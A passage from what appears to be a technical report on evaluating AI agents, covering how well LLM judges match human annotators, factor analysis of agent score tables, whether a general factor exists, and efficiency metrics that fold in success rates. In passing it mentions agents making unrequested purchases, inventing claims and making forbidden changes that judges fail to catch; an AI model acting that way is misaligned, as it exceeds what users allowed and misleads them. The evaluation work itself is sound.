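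They attribute the improvement to several design choices combined. The judge writes its criteria before it sees the run, so it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's own account. It also gives separate scores for how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result, so an agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page can still score well for its work. An unrequested purchase or an invented claim counts against both scores, so they would correlate to some extent even if the underlying traits were unrelated.

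Two other studies report even closer agreement with people. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents on 16 computer applications, the judge and human annotators agreed in 97.0% of runs on whether the agent had fully succeeded (kappa 0.94). The annotators found no complete failures among the 480 accepted runs they checked. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on mobile phones, a judge agreed with annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. Both judges decide whether an agent met the goal or a specific criterion, which is easier to check than compliance with a long policy.

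Im tested the reply by giving stronger judges the 120 labelled episodes with full transcripts. For each judge, the table shows how many of the 11 forbidden changes it passed and how many episodes it failed out of the 55 that the annotators considered correct on all three questions.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed | Correct episodes failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 11 | 1 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 of 11 | 0 of 55 |
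| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 of 11 | 3 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 |

Without the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini at recognising correctly handled tasks. It agreed with the annotators on 74% of episodes, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1 mini. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures, and its agreement fell to 58%. So the same model could be lenient or severe depending on its prompt. Im tried only one basic prompt design, and a judge that checked each clause of the policy against the evidence, as Rosset and colleagues do with their criteria, might do better.

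A better judge can therefore remove much of the error in utility scores, but nobody has shown that it can do this for policy compliance. Human labels are also a less useful standard for compliance, because annotators often disagree.

High overall agreement does not guarantee a fair ranking. With ten agents and equal numbers of runs, a judge that is right 97% of the time could make all its errors on one agent and get 30% of that agent's runs wrong. The furniture retailer should therefore have people check some runs from each of its thirty models and compare the judge's error rates across models. This would reveal large differences but not small ones. If a judge wrongly passes about 18% of failures, the retailer would need more than 11,000 failed runs from each of two models to measure the difference between their rates to within one point. A one-point difference could account for a narrow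 lead in judged scores.

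## Running a factor analysis on a table of agent scores

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations a few at a time, whereas factor analysis uses all of them at once to estimate how many hidden factors would be enough to explain them. It needs only a table of scores with agents in the rows and metrics in the columns. But the result depends on which agents the analyst includes, how many factors they keep and whether they let the factors correlate.

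### The common factor model

The common factor model extends the equation for a reflective construct to any number of factors, with a residual for whatever they leave out:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + residual.

Analysts usually standardise each metric first, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a metric then loads 0.84 on a single factor, the factor accounts for 0.84², or about 70%, of its variance. That 70% is the metric's communality, and the remaining 30% is its uniqueness.

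A metric's uniqueness contains noise and any real quality that no other metric in the table shares. A leaderboard with nine success metrics and one integrity metric therefore can't produce an integrity factor. Whatever is specific to integrity becomes part of that metric's uniqueness, however well the metric measures it.

Principal component analysis looks similar to factor analysis but has no residuals. It finds the weighted sum of the metrics that varies most across agents, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The squared weights in each sum add up to 1, and the variance of each sum is called an eigenvalue.

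Suppose every pair of six metrics correlates at 0.7. The sum of the six standardised scores has a variance of 6 + 30 × 0.7 = 27, because each metric contributes 1 and each of the 15 pairs contributes 0.7 twice. Giving every metric a weight of 1/√6 divides this variance by 6, so the first eigenvalue is 4.5, or 75% of the total variance of 6. The other five eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

A one-factor model of the same table gives each metric a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84, and attributes 70% of the variance to the factor. The first principal component explains 75% because it includes some of the variance unique to each metric. Even if the six metrics were unrelated, the first component would explain a sixth of the variance. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns describes principal components as a factor model that sets all residuals to zero, as if no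 benchmark had quirks of wording or format.

In an exploratory factor analysis, every metric may load on every factor, and the analyst interprets the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory one, the analyst fixes some loadings at zero in advance. The furniture retailer has declared which two measures belong to each trait, so it should use a confirmatory analysis. An exploratory analysis suits a public leaderboard that hasn't assigned its metrics to traits, but the analyst needs new agents to test the resulting factors.

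### Which agents to include

Counting fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of one base model as independent agents makes results look more precise than they are. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, call this pseudo-replication and warn that it also biases the factor structure towards the largest model families.

Including near-identical variants of one model can greatly inflate the correlation between two scores. Suppose success and compliance scores are uncorrelated across twenty models, and a developer then adds ten near-identical variants of another model that is two standard deviations above average on both. The correlation across all thirty rows is 0.57, compared with 0.16 if only one of the variants is included.

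Treating near-identical settings of the same model as independent rows makes correlations look more precise than they are. If a table's thirty rows are ten models with three such settings each, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.92. The usual formula, which assumes thirty independent models, gives 0.45 to 0.85.

One remedy is to keep a single row per base model. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard where a model could have several rows with different reasoning settings. Keeping one row per model cut the table from 96 rows to 89 and raised the first factor's share of common variance (the variance that the factors together explain) from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because such a small change in the data moved the share this much, it should be reported with an uncertainty interval.

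Tables that mix scaffolds need more preparation. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied how 80 models act and write in 50 scaffolds. They excluded models fine-tuned for particular tasks and any scaffold that had run only one model, since its effect would be hard to separate from the model's. They then estimated the average effects of each task and scaffold and subtracted them before averaging each model's results.

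### Scores near the limits and missing cells

Percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%. Analysts can stretch these differences by converting each success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as 0.41, and a rise from 89% to 99% as 2.50. For multiple-choice tests, Kearns also adjusts for the score expected from guessing.

Transforming the scores before a factor analysis can change the apparent number of traits. In Kearns's analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, the largest factor explained 72% of the common variance in raw scores, but after the transformation the two largest explained 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, the transformation instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. An analyst should therefore choose the scale in advance or report both results.

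The log-odds transformation also magnifies luck near 0% and 100%. Log-odds are infinite at those two scores, so analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each count. On a test of 50 tasks, going from 49 to 50 successes then moves the transformed score about 14 times as far as going from 25 to 26. If most agents are near the ceiling, it's better to use a stricter metric.

An analyst must also decide how to handle missing cells, because keeping only complete rows may discard most of the table. Before looking at any scores, Zhu decided to keep benchmarks with at least 60 models, and models with results on at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that passed. This left 421 rows on the final twelve benchmarks, but only 96 were complete, mostly because few models had results on the newer tests of professional work. Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96. Kearns dropped only 181 of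 4,576 models, after finding no link between missing scores and a model's size, date or performance.

The other option is to calculate each correlation from whichever agents have both scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this, requiring at least five models per pair of benchmarks. With five models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.98, so a table of such correlations is a poor basis for counting factors. The paper's component analysis uses complete data but includes only 19 models.

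### How many factors to keep

The simplest rule, usually called the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single metric does. This rule can miss a real trait. Suppose three of the six metrics measure utility and three measure integrity, and metrics of the same trait correlate at 0.7. The first component adds all six metrics, and the second subtracts the integrity metrics from the utility metrics. If metrics of different traits correlate at b, the first two eigenvalues are

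1 + 2 × 0.7 ± 3b = 2.4 ± 3b.

Every metric has a loading of √0.7 on its own trait, so the correlation between the traits is b / 0.7.

| Correlation between metrics of different traits | Correlation between the traits | First two eigenvalues | Factors kept by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 3.3 and 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.9 and 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.5 and 0.3 | 1 |

In the middle row, the rule gives one factor although the scores depend on two traits that correlate at only 0.71. Adding agents wouldn't change this, because these eigenvalues contain no sampling error.

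In small samples with many metrics, the rule tends to keep too many factors instead, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when no factor exists. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, using this rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. In random data of that size, more than a dozen eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be a little above 3. Some of the eight factors may therefore be noise, although the paper does not claim that eight is the only correct number.

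Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with a simulation. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that the analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each with as many agents and metrics as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. Starting with the largest, each real eigenvalue is compared with the average, or the 95th percentile, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank, and the analyst keeps factors until one fails to exceed it. According to *Risky Business*, comparative studies consistently favour this method over the threshold of 1 and over looking for a bend in a plot of eigenvalues. The choice between the average and the 95th percentile seems to matter less, since *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* cites recent simulations that found no difference.

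*AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, provides a real table with six columns. Its first eigenvalue across 83 models is 4.89, far above the random threshold of 1.53. To check stability, the analysis repeated the extraction on 500 random draws of 60 models each. This is a mild test because two draws share about 43 models on average.

A dominant first factor does not show how many other factors there are. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors in the first study and only one in the second.

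Parallel analysis would also fail to detect the second trait in the middle row of the table above, because the second of the six eigenvalues is 0.9 and its threshold stays above 1 however many agents there are. Zhu's second eigenvalue was similar, at 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57. Zhu kept one factor, but that result is compatible with several strongly correlated traits. On the same data, the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, was best for the model with four factors.

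Zhao and colleagues use a version that can detect such a trait. They replace each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the metric's communality, which removes the metric's unique variance. With the exact communalities of 0.7, the eigenvalues in the example become 3.6, 0.6 and four zeros. The eigenvalues from random data approach zero as the number of agents grows, so with enough agents the second factor's 0.6 exceeds the random value.

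Thirty agents may be too few even for this version. With 30 agents, correlations between unrelated metrics have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for 83 agents, so the random eigenvalues are higher. Either version could then miss even the second trait in the top row, where the traits correlate at only 0.43.

### Rotating the factors

The number of factors does not determine their loadings. In the example with a trait correlation of 0.71, the unrotated two-factor solution has a general factor, with loadings of 0.77 on all six metrics, and a second factor that contrasts utility with integrity, with loadings of 0.32 and −0.32. Analysts usually rotate such a solution to make each factor easier to interpret, which changes the loadings but not the correlations that the model predicts.

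Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. In this example, it gives each metric a loading of 0.77 on its own trait and 0.32 on the other, as if every utility metric also measured some integrity. An oblique rotation lets factors correlate, so it can recover the traits as the example defines them, with loadings of 0.84 and 0 and a correlation of 0.71 between the factors. An analyst needs an oblique rotation to find out whether traits are separate but related. Zhu used one called oblimin and found that the last of the three factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72 with the other two.

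Rotation also changes how dominant a factor looks. Before rotation, the two factors in the example explain 86% and 14% of the common variance, and after varimax each explains 50%. Zhu therefore calculates the first factor's share before rotation.

Zhao and colleagues used varimax rotation. They analysed what agents do separately from how they write, so no factor could have covered both. If the retailer analysed utility and integrity in separate runs, it would assume the separation it wants to test.

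### Four models of the same correlations

A confirmatory analysis can compare several explanations. The table shows four common models applied to the example in which metrics correlate at 0.7 within a trait and 0.5 between traits.

| Model | What produces the scores | Best estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | A single quality | Loadings of 0.76 |
| Correlated factors | Two traits that may correlate | Loadings of 0.84, correlation of 0.71 |
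| Second-order | A general factor that affects the metrics only through the two traits | Loadings of 0.84 on the traits, which load at 0.85 on the general factor |
| Bifactor | A general factor that affects every metric directly, plus a specific factor for each group of metrics | Loadings of 0.71 on the general factor and 0.45 on the specific ones |

The one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.58 for every pair, so it is wrong by 0.12 within traits and 0.08 between them. Its standardised root mean square residual, a measure of the typical error, is 0.083. That is within the 0.10 that Kearns treats as acceptable, but above the stricter limit of 0.08 that Hardy and colleagues cite.

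Directly comparing a one-factor model with a two-factor model could reveal a second factor that the eigenvalue rule would miss. If thirty independent agents showed exactly these correlations, a likelihood-ratio test of one factor against two correlated factors would give a statistic of about 16.9, far above the usual critical value of 3.84. The retailer would have to assign the metrics to factors before seeing the scores, and the result would show only that the correlation between the factors is below 1. The second factor could also be a method effect, if a judge model scored all three integrity metrics and a program scored the others.

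Fit can't distinguish the other three models, because all of them reproduce the correlations exactly. In the bifactor model, two metrics of the same trait correlate at 0.71² + 0.45² = 0.70, and two metrics of different traits correlate at 0.71² = 0.50. In the second-order model, the correlations are 0.84² = 0.70 for the same trait and 0.84² × 0.85² = 0.50 for different traits, apart from rounding.

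The retailer's own design, with three traits and two measures of each, has the same problem. The correlated-factor and second-order models each have 15 unknowns. A bifactor model also has 15 if the two measures of each trait have equal loadings on that trait's specific factor, which this design requires for a unique solution. Unless an estimate takes an impossible value, all three models predict the same correlations. To choose among them, the retailer would need different evidence, such as an experiment that gives agents a clearer policy and checks whether compliance rises while success stays the same.

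### Fit to new data

A flexible factor model can fit patterns unrelated to the traits its factors are named after. Hardy and colleagues tested this with more than 4,000 language models and six benchmarks of question-answering, reasoning and instruction-following. They repeatedly drew small samples of questions and fitted six factor structures. One structure had a single factor, and the other five had a factor for each benchmark. They then shuffled the benchmark labels among the questions and fitted the structures again.

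The comparative fit index (CFI) in the table ranges from 0, for a model that fits no better than one that assumes no questions correlate, to 1, for a perfect fit. AUC again measures how well a model separates correct from wrong answers in data it was not fitted to.

| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
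| One factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits better with meaningless labels than any other structure does with the correct ones. But it predicts held-out answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model, which Hardy and colleagues prefer. Even the ordinary bifactor model loses little fit when they shuffle the labels, so its good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures a separate skill.

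Hardy and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to overfitting, but this may not be the whole explanation. The correlated-factor model has an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the independent-factor model, yet the two differ only by 15 correlations, which is very few to estimate from data on thousands of evaluated models. The way the software estimated each evaluated model's factor scores may also have contributed.

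An analyst can also hold out a whole benchmark. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time, estimated the factors from the others on four-fifths of the models, and predicted the missing benchmark for the remaining fifth. For the four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, using three factors gave better predictions than a simple average of the other scores, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where a benchmark's variance is 1. This result held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

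Parallel analysis had kept only one factor in the same data. The two results are compatible because a second dimension can improve predictions slightly without producing an eigenvalue above the random threshold. The gain also doesn't show that professional work is a separate trait, since three factors also predicted most of the academic and technical benchmarks better.

### Reversed metrics and shares that add up to one

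Lower values are better for cost, unlike for success rate and the other metrics. Leaving a cost column unreversed changes only the signs of its correlations and loadings, not the eigenvalues, but it distorts an average of the columns. If six metrics correlate at 0.7 with each other when they all point the same way, their average correlates at 0.97 with the common factor. If two of the six are unreversed costs, this falls to 0.78.

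The analyst can reverse cost by subtracting it from a constant or by taking its inverse, but the two methods give different correlations because the inverse stretches the differences between cheap agents. Taking the logarithm of cost first avoids the problem, since the logarithm of 1/cost is minus the logarithm of cost. If efficiency still correlates negatively with success after the reversal, the data contain a trade-off in which more successful agents tend to cost more.

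Shares that must add up to 100% create a different error. Suppose every episode ends in success, an honest refusal or a failure, and the leaderboard reports all three shares. An agent with more of one outcome must have less of the other two combined. If the three shares have equal variance, each pair correlates at −0.5, and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The eigenvalue rule then gives two factors, even though the correlations exist only because the shares add up to 100%.

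Dropping one column doesn't solve this, because the remaining two still correlate at −0.5. The leaderboard could instead report success as a share of all episodes, and honest refusals as a share of unsuccessful episodes. Neither score then limits the other, except that the refusal share is undefined for an agent that succeeds every time.

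## What factor analyses have found, and what a general factor shows

The earliest factor analyses of language models found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews two of them. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and kept three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and they attributed this to the small sample.

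Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They first grouped the tasks according to a theory of human intelligence, with separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The factor structure they accepted has a general factor, which explains about 66% of the variance in scores, and a second factor that combines reading and writing with subject knowledge.

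### One large factor in success scores

Newer tables also point to one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor explains 75% of the variance. The loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. The two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench, load at 0.83 and 0.82, about the same as the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

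This result doesn't rule out a separate trait for agentic work. If the general factor were the only link between Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench, they would correlate at 0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68. A higher correlation would suggest that they share something else. But even if they correlated at 0.88, the extra factor would account for only about 4% of the variance in the whole table, and parallel analysis would probably miss it.

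In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues compared six structures and preferred the bifactor model. They also used it to estimate how the general factor and each benchmark's specific factor vary with a model's tuning and its size, measured by the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). They allowed for differences between the contributors who had submitted the models. The table gives two of the estimated effects, each on the factor's own scale.

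| Factor | Tenfold increase in size | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | −0.22 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.07 | −0.66 |
| "Soft" reasoning (MuSR) | 0.04 | −1.03 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −0.08 | 1.82 |

Larger models score much higher on the general factor and somewhat higher on the knowledge factor. Scores on the instruction-following factor hardly depend on size, but they are much higher in models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks. Instruction-tuned models score lower on the soft-reasoning factor, though that estimate is much less stable across samples of questions. A general factor can therefore coexist with specific abilities that move in opposite directions. These data are observational, so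 instruction tuning may not be the cause of these differences.

All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related, and some pairs of questions still correlated after Hardy and colleagues had removed the general and specific factors. Grouping questions by benchmark therefore doesn't capture everything they have in common. Some of the remaining similarity may come from shared features of the tests, such as answer format.

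Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gives a similar order overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% remains in the top 1%. If random noise alone explained the differences between two rankings with this correlation, about half of those models would have remained.

Hardy and colleagues attribute the change to noise in the benchmark ecosystem, in which they include the practices of different contributors. The best entries may have ranked highly because they were tuned for particular benchmarks. The method may also have contributed, because it estimates a model's general factor partly from its size and tuning, which pulls the estimates for exceptional models towards the average for similar models. In either case, the leaderboard was not a good guide to which models ranked highest on the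 general factor, even though that factor was strong.

### Whether the factor is only model size

In *Quantifying construct validity*, Kearns suspected that the general factor was a stand-in for model size. For each of 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the residuals between tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a total of 19. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains. The number of parameters doesn't reflect the amount or quality of the training data, so a fuller measure of scale might explain more.

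Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. The main evidence is a factor model in which size influences the abilities and no single factor dominates. But Kearns also converts the scores to log-odds in this model, and that conversion had already broken up the large factor before size was added. Adding size lowers the second-largest factor's share from 37% to 36% and leaves the largest at 41% and the third at 14%.

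All three factors also rise with size, so they probably correlate with each other. A second-order analysis might find a general factor above them.

Size and general ability may be compatible explanations. A larger training budget might strengthen one ability that helps with every task, or many separate skills at once. Controlling for size removes the shared variation in both cases, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 does not show which occurred.

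### Agents scored on several qualities

Most of the benchmarks in these analyses measure success. To find out whether different qualities also share a factor, we need scores for each agent on more than one quality. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) provides these for coding agents. Each agent worked through 16 Java programming scenarios twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one. Automated checks, such as software tests, produced one score. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave five more for the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with.

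Across 15 agents, every pair of the six scores correlated positively, from 0.40 to 0.96. Podivilov and colleagues attribute this to a broad "quality factor". Scores for the end result, which is close to utility, and for compliance with instructions, which is part of integrity, correlated at 0.89, but the same judge gave both. The ten correlations between two judge scores average 0.87, while the five between a judge score and the automated checks average 0.59. This gap may reflect what Campbell and Fiske call a method effect, in which scores correlate partly because they were produced by the same method.

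Noise could produce the same gap. When Podivilov and colleagues ran one mid-range agent five times, it passed the automated checks in every run on 15 of the 32 scenario-and-user combinations, failed every time on one, and gave mixed results on 16. These counts imply that luck gives its pass rate a standard deviation of about 6 points. The standard deviation across the agents on the leaderboard, excluding one that had trouble with its provider's software, is about 8 points. If the other agents' results vary as much between runs, the automated score has a reliability of about 0.4. A true correlation of 0.90 with a noise-free judge score would then appear as about 0.57, close to the 0.59 in the data. So we can't tell from the table whether the judge is marking an overall impression.

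Podivilov and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of overall quality by dividing each of an agent's six scores by their average, then correlating the results. Most correlations became weak or negative. The lowest, −0.74, was between the automated checks and pleasantness. They concluded that the scores carry largely non-redundant information.

However, an agent's six adjusted scores always add up to the same total. With equal variances, this alone would produce an average correlation of −0.20, close to the −0.16 in the adjusted table. Only the most extreme correlations need another explanation, and with 15 agents even those are uncertain.

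Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, report what looks like the opposite result. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The researchers had a judge model assess traces of research tasks on six metrics: plan quality, plan adherence, tool selection, tool calling, logical consistency and efficiency. For each trace, they recorded only whether the judge found a failure on each metric. Agreement between the metrics was low on all four statistics they used, and they concluded that the metrics detect non-overlapping kinds of error.

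*AgentLens* compares agents with each other. All the research traces Jia and colleagues used came from one agent, so their result describes how failures combine within that agent's attempts. Metrics can be almost unrelated across one agent's attempts and still rank different agents similarly.

Pooling traces from many agents would still leave the correlations low, because most of the variation in single attempts doesn't depend on which agent made them. Suppose agents' success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Differences between agents then account for 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance in individual outcomes. If they also account for 4% of the variance in a second metric, and the two metrics correlate at 0.90 across agents but not at all among each agent's own attempts, their correlation across all attempts is 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036.

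The evidence that the six metrics are distinct is also weaker than it sounds. Human annotators matched each known error to the metrics that should catch it. They made 570 matches for the 281 errors in the test half of the data, about two per error, so the metrics overlap considerably by definition. Reducing each metric to a yes or no can hide this overlap. If one metric flags a failure in 90% of traces and another in 20%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.17, even when every trace with the rarer failure also has the common one.

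*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" to mean consistency, robustness, safety and predictability (including whether an agent's confidence matches its results). As models have improved, their reliability in this sense has risen more slowly than their accuracy, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely any on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several tools.

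Slow improvement alone is not evidence of a separate trait. If accuracy rises steadily from 30% to 90% over a series of models while consistency rises steadily from 60% to 70%, the two correlate at 1. The study's more informative finding is that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve as models get larger, but consistency often gets worse. Consistency would then load weakly or negatively on a general factor that rises with size.

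Part of the decline may be a side effect of better performance. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task gets the same result in two attempts about 90% of the time, because it nearly always fails, while an agent with a 50% chance does so only half the time. Unless the measure of consistency corrects for this, a small model can look consistent because it is bad at the task.

### Why one factor need not mean one ability

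Suppose every pair of success metrics in a table correlates at 0.70 across models. A single ability could produce this pattern if each metric had a loading of 0.84 on it, but so could other mechanisms.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent skills. If there were 1,000 equally important skills and each benchmark required a random 700 of them, any two benchmarks would share about 490 skills, and their scores would correlate at 490 / 700 = 0.70. A factor analysis would then find one factor with loadings of 0.84, even though no general ability existed. For agents, the skills might include reading long documents, writing valid tool calls and noticing error messages.

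Progress over time can also create a general factor. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Benchmark tables often include models released over several years, during which developers increased their training budgets and improved their methods. Suppose two metrics are unrelated among models of the same generation, but differences between generations account for 70% of the variance in each. If the generation averages rise together, the overall correlation is again 0.70.

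| Explanation | What produces a correlation of 0.70 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Every metric loads on it at 0.84 | Training that improves one metric also improves the others in proportion to their loadings |
| Overlapping skills | Each metric uses 70% of the skills | Training one skill improves only the metrics that use it |
| Progress over time | 70% of the variance lies between generations | The correlation disappears among models of the same generation |

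The explanations are compatible. In *AI Cartography*, the instruction-tuned models were much better on one specific factor and worse on another. This pattern fits partly separate skills better than a single ability. But a general ability could exist alongside such skills, and only a controlled training experiment would show how tuning affects both.

Comparisons among current models partially test the third explanation. Podivilov and colleagues compared the average of their six scores, a measure of coding agents' overall quality, with public benchmark results for 11 models. This average had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench and −0.41 with IFBench, a test of following instructions. Both benchmarks load above 0.80 on the general factor in the table of 156 models, so one might have expected strong positive correlations.

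Eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion. The correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval from about −0.74 to 0.41, so the true value could be moderately positive. Restricting a sample to models with similar scores also lowers correlations. If two metrics correlate at 0.70 in a broad sample, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28 among models whose scores on the first metric have 30% of the original spread. A dominant factor across 156 models is therefore compatible with weak correlations among the few leading models a buyer is likely to consider, and the correlations among those few matter more to the buyer.

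The general factor also depends on which measures are missing from the table. If ten success benchmarks correlate at 0.75 with each other, the general factor accounts for 75% of the total variance. Adding an integrity score unrelated to all of them lowers that share only to 68%. Most readers would still call the factor dominant, although it explains none of the variation in integrity. A large share may therefore show mainly that the table contains many measures of success and few of anything else. *AgentLens*, for example, records the cost and response time of every run but leaves both out of its quality index. Adding a column labelled "safety" would not necessarily fill such a gap, since some safety benchmarks mostly track capability.

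*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* includes a test that may fall outside the usual factor. The paper adapted three psychological tests for ten models, and the average score on them correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the model chooses the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With so few models, the low correlation may be due to chance. Still, a table of scores without such puzzles could not have shown the difference.

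### Predicting new benchmarks

A general factor may be useful even if nobody knows what produces it, because it can predict results on tasks a model has not yet attempted. In a study that Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The first explained about 80% of the variance. They used the components to predict performance on more complex tasks, fitting their formula to weaker models and extrapolating to stronger ones. These predictions were more accurate than those based on training compute or parameter count.

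Kearns ran a similar test on the 19 reasoning tasks, treating each in turn as the new task. Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the new task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Five factors, with size included | 1.16 |
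| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both methods that used scores on other tasks predicted performance better than model size alone on all 19 tasks, so those scores contain information about a new task that size does not. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant. Both used five dimensions, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the general factor alone. The tasks were also similar, since all were multiple choice and came from one collection. The October 2026 study of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested agents on less similar tasks, and its estimated shared model effect matched outside rankings better than a simple average of scores did.

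Successful prediction does not favour a single ability over other explanations, because overlapping skills and progress over time would also make it possible. Shoe size can predict a child's vocabulary even though the two measure different things. The prediction would fail among children of the same age, and it would not help a teacher improve their vocabulary. Likewise, a general factor may help a buyer guess how an ordinary new model will do on a success benchmark it hasn't been tested on, but it is a poorer guide to how a model will change after a developer trains it for one benchmark.

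It is also a poor guide to integrity unless someone has tested how well it predicts integrity. The furniture retailer could run this test with its thirty models by estimating a general factor from the utility measures alone and using it to predict the human annotators' integrity scores for models left out of the fitting. It would then compare the errors with those of predictions based on the judge model's integrity scores. If one quality explains both traits, the utility measures should predict nearly as well as the judge model's scores, after allowing for differences in noise. The retailer would first have to check that the judge model's integrity scores don't just measure utility.

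## Testing whether efficiency is separate from task success

The furniture retailer also needs to know whether models that complete more tasks are more efficient. The answer depends partly on its formula for efficiency, because many common formulas contain the success rate. One of them is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

If each attempt costs $1, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per success, and one that succeeds 40% of the time costs $2.50. The first looks twice as efficient, although both spend the same on each attempt.

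How strong this built-in correlation is depends on how much costs vary. Suppose cost per attempt is unrelated to success, and agents typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.35 on both. On a logarithmic scale, successes per dollar would then correlate with success at 0.71. If costs differed by a factor of 3.3, the correlation would be only 0.24, because successes per dollar would mostly reflect cost.

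*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes both cost per success and "cost-normalized accuracy", which is the success rate divided by the cost per task. The two are reciprocals, apart from a constant, so agreement between them is not evidence of convergent validity.

Step-based measures can have the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the smallest possible number of steps by the number the agent took, and gives every failed run a zero. Two agents that always take twice as many steps as necessary, but succeed 80% and 40% of the time, would average 0.40 and 0.20. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives a research agent an overall score of zero for a wrong answer. Its efficiency component also penalises consecutive actions that bring the agent no closer to the correct answer, so it partly measures progress towards success.

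### Comparing matched tasks by outcome

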